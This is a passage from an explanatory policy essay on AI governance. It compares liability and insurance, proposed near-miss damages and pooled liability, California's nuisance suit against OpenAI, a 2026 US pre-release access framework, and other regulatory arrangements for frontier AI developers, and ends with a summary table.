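### Liability and insurance

Under liability law, nobody has to write a detailed rule in advance. A company whose carelessness injures someone may have to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to look for precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. In choosing them, it can use everything it knows, including things no regulator could find out. This works reasonably well when the company can afford to pay for the harm and victims can prove what caused it.

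Liability works badly when the harm could exceed what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage, and a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution prevents $50 billion of expected damage a year, which is 0.5% of $10 trillion. But the company can't lose more than the $500 billion it is worth, so the precaution saves it only $2.5 billion. If the precaution costs $10 billion, the company won't take it, even though the public would gain five times its cost. Lawyers call a company in this position "judgment-proof".

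Insurance doesn't close the gap, because insurers' cover is limited too. If the developer had to carry a $500 million policy, the size Thomas gives for private nuclear cover, the same precaution would save its insurer only $2.5 million a year. The insurer would have little reason to pay for a serious inspection, let alone demand a precaution costing billions. In nuclear power, the government provides additional cover beyond what private insurers provide.

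Insurers can still get companies to drop bad habits. Thomas recounts that cybersecurity insurers failed for decades to make their customers safer, partly because the data were secret and quickly went out of date. In recent years they have succeeded mainly by insisting on long-established basics, such as prompt software updates and a second proof of identity at login. An insurer could refuse to cover an AI lab that tests dangerous models on a badly isolated network, but it is much less likely to know what would make the most advanced model safe.

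Some proposals try to make companies pay before a catastrophe. A court could award extra damages after a near miss, in proportion to how bad it might have been. If one incident in a thousand like the attack on Hugging Face would end in a $10 trillion disaster, the right charge for each is $10 billion, which a large developer could pay. At one in a million, the charge falls to $10 million. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and Thomas adds that the law would have to define a near miss and update the definition as models change.

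Another proposal would make all developers share whatever one of them couldn't pay. Six companies worth $500 billion each could cover $3 trillion instead of $500 billion, and each would have a strong reason to care about the others' safety. They would probably negotiate rules for one another. Thomas objects that this recreates an SRO in private, without public comment or a supervising agency.

California's nuisance claim against OpenAI is a more modest way to act early. California is asking a judge to treat unsafe testing as a present danger to the public and order changes before anything worse happens. Such an order wouldn't depend on whether OpenAI could pay for a catastrophe, but it would bind only OpenAI, and the judge would need a lot of technical help to write it well.

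### Government access before release

The voluntary framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026 would give the US government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release. The order leaves the director of the National Security Agency to define which models it covers, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The order also disclaims any licensing requirement.

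The government's next actions resembled licensing. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the arrangement had become a licensing system in practice.

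The argument is persuasive as a description of incentives. If a company expects the government to pull a model that officials dislike, it needs their approval whatever the order says. Although the order creates no duty to submit a model, and two cases in one summer are not many, a company planning a release has no safe way to find out whether the government would act again.

Unlike an ordinary licence, the framework had no publicly known conditions, deadline for decisions or right of appeal. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November. Without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials hold every company to the same standard or favour some over others. Favouritism is a particular worry because one of the affected companies has quarrelled with the Pentagon.

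Access before release still has advantages. Government testers examine the model itself instead of a company's description of it, and they can change their tests for each new model. The export controls also took frontier models off the market within days, which no safety framework or lawsuit has done. Officials could publish the criteria, the deadlines and a way to appeal while keeping the most sensitive tests secret.

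Thirty days before release is late for some dangers, however, because a company's staff may have used the model for months by then.

### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Penalty | Tests it helps with | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State framework laws | The company, on topics set by law | State officials, and outside auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Up to $1 million per violation in California, $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Compliance, coverage, some durability | A company can write weak or vague rules |
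| EU AI Act and code of practice | Legislators set duties, and experts describe how to meet them | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Coverage, compliance, durability, some stringency | Companies still judge much of their own risk |
| Deception cases | The company, in its public statements | FTC, state attorneys general, courts | Fines, loss of profits, court orders | Compliance | Companies learn to promise less |
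| Supervised SRO (proposed for AI) | Industry body, with agency approval | Industry body and agency | Fines, suspension of a model, a ban | All five, if the agency is strong | A few large members could capture it |
| Regulatory markets (proposed) | Government sets the result, private regulators the method | Licensed regulators, which the government checks | Set by law, with loss of licence for a bad regulator | Stringency, compliance, keeping up | Regulators may compete by being lenient |
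| California's SB 813 | The state sets criteria for verifiers | Verifiers that the company hires | None, though an audit may help in court | Some compliance | Careless companies can stay out |
| Liability and insurance | Courts and insurers | Courts after harm, insurers before it | Damages, higher premiums | Compliance and keeping up, for harms a company can pay for | Companies and insurers can't pay for a catastrophe |
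| US access before release | Federal officials, without published criteria | Federal testers | None in the order, but officials have used export controls | Keeping up, possibly stringency | Companies can't predict or appeal decisions |
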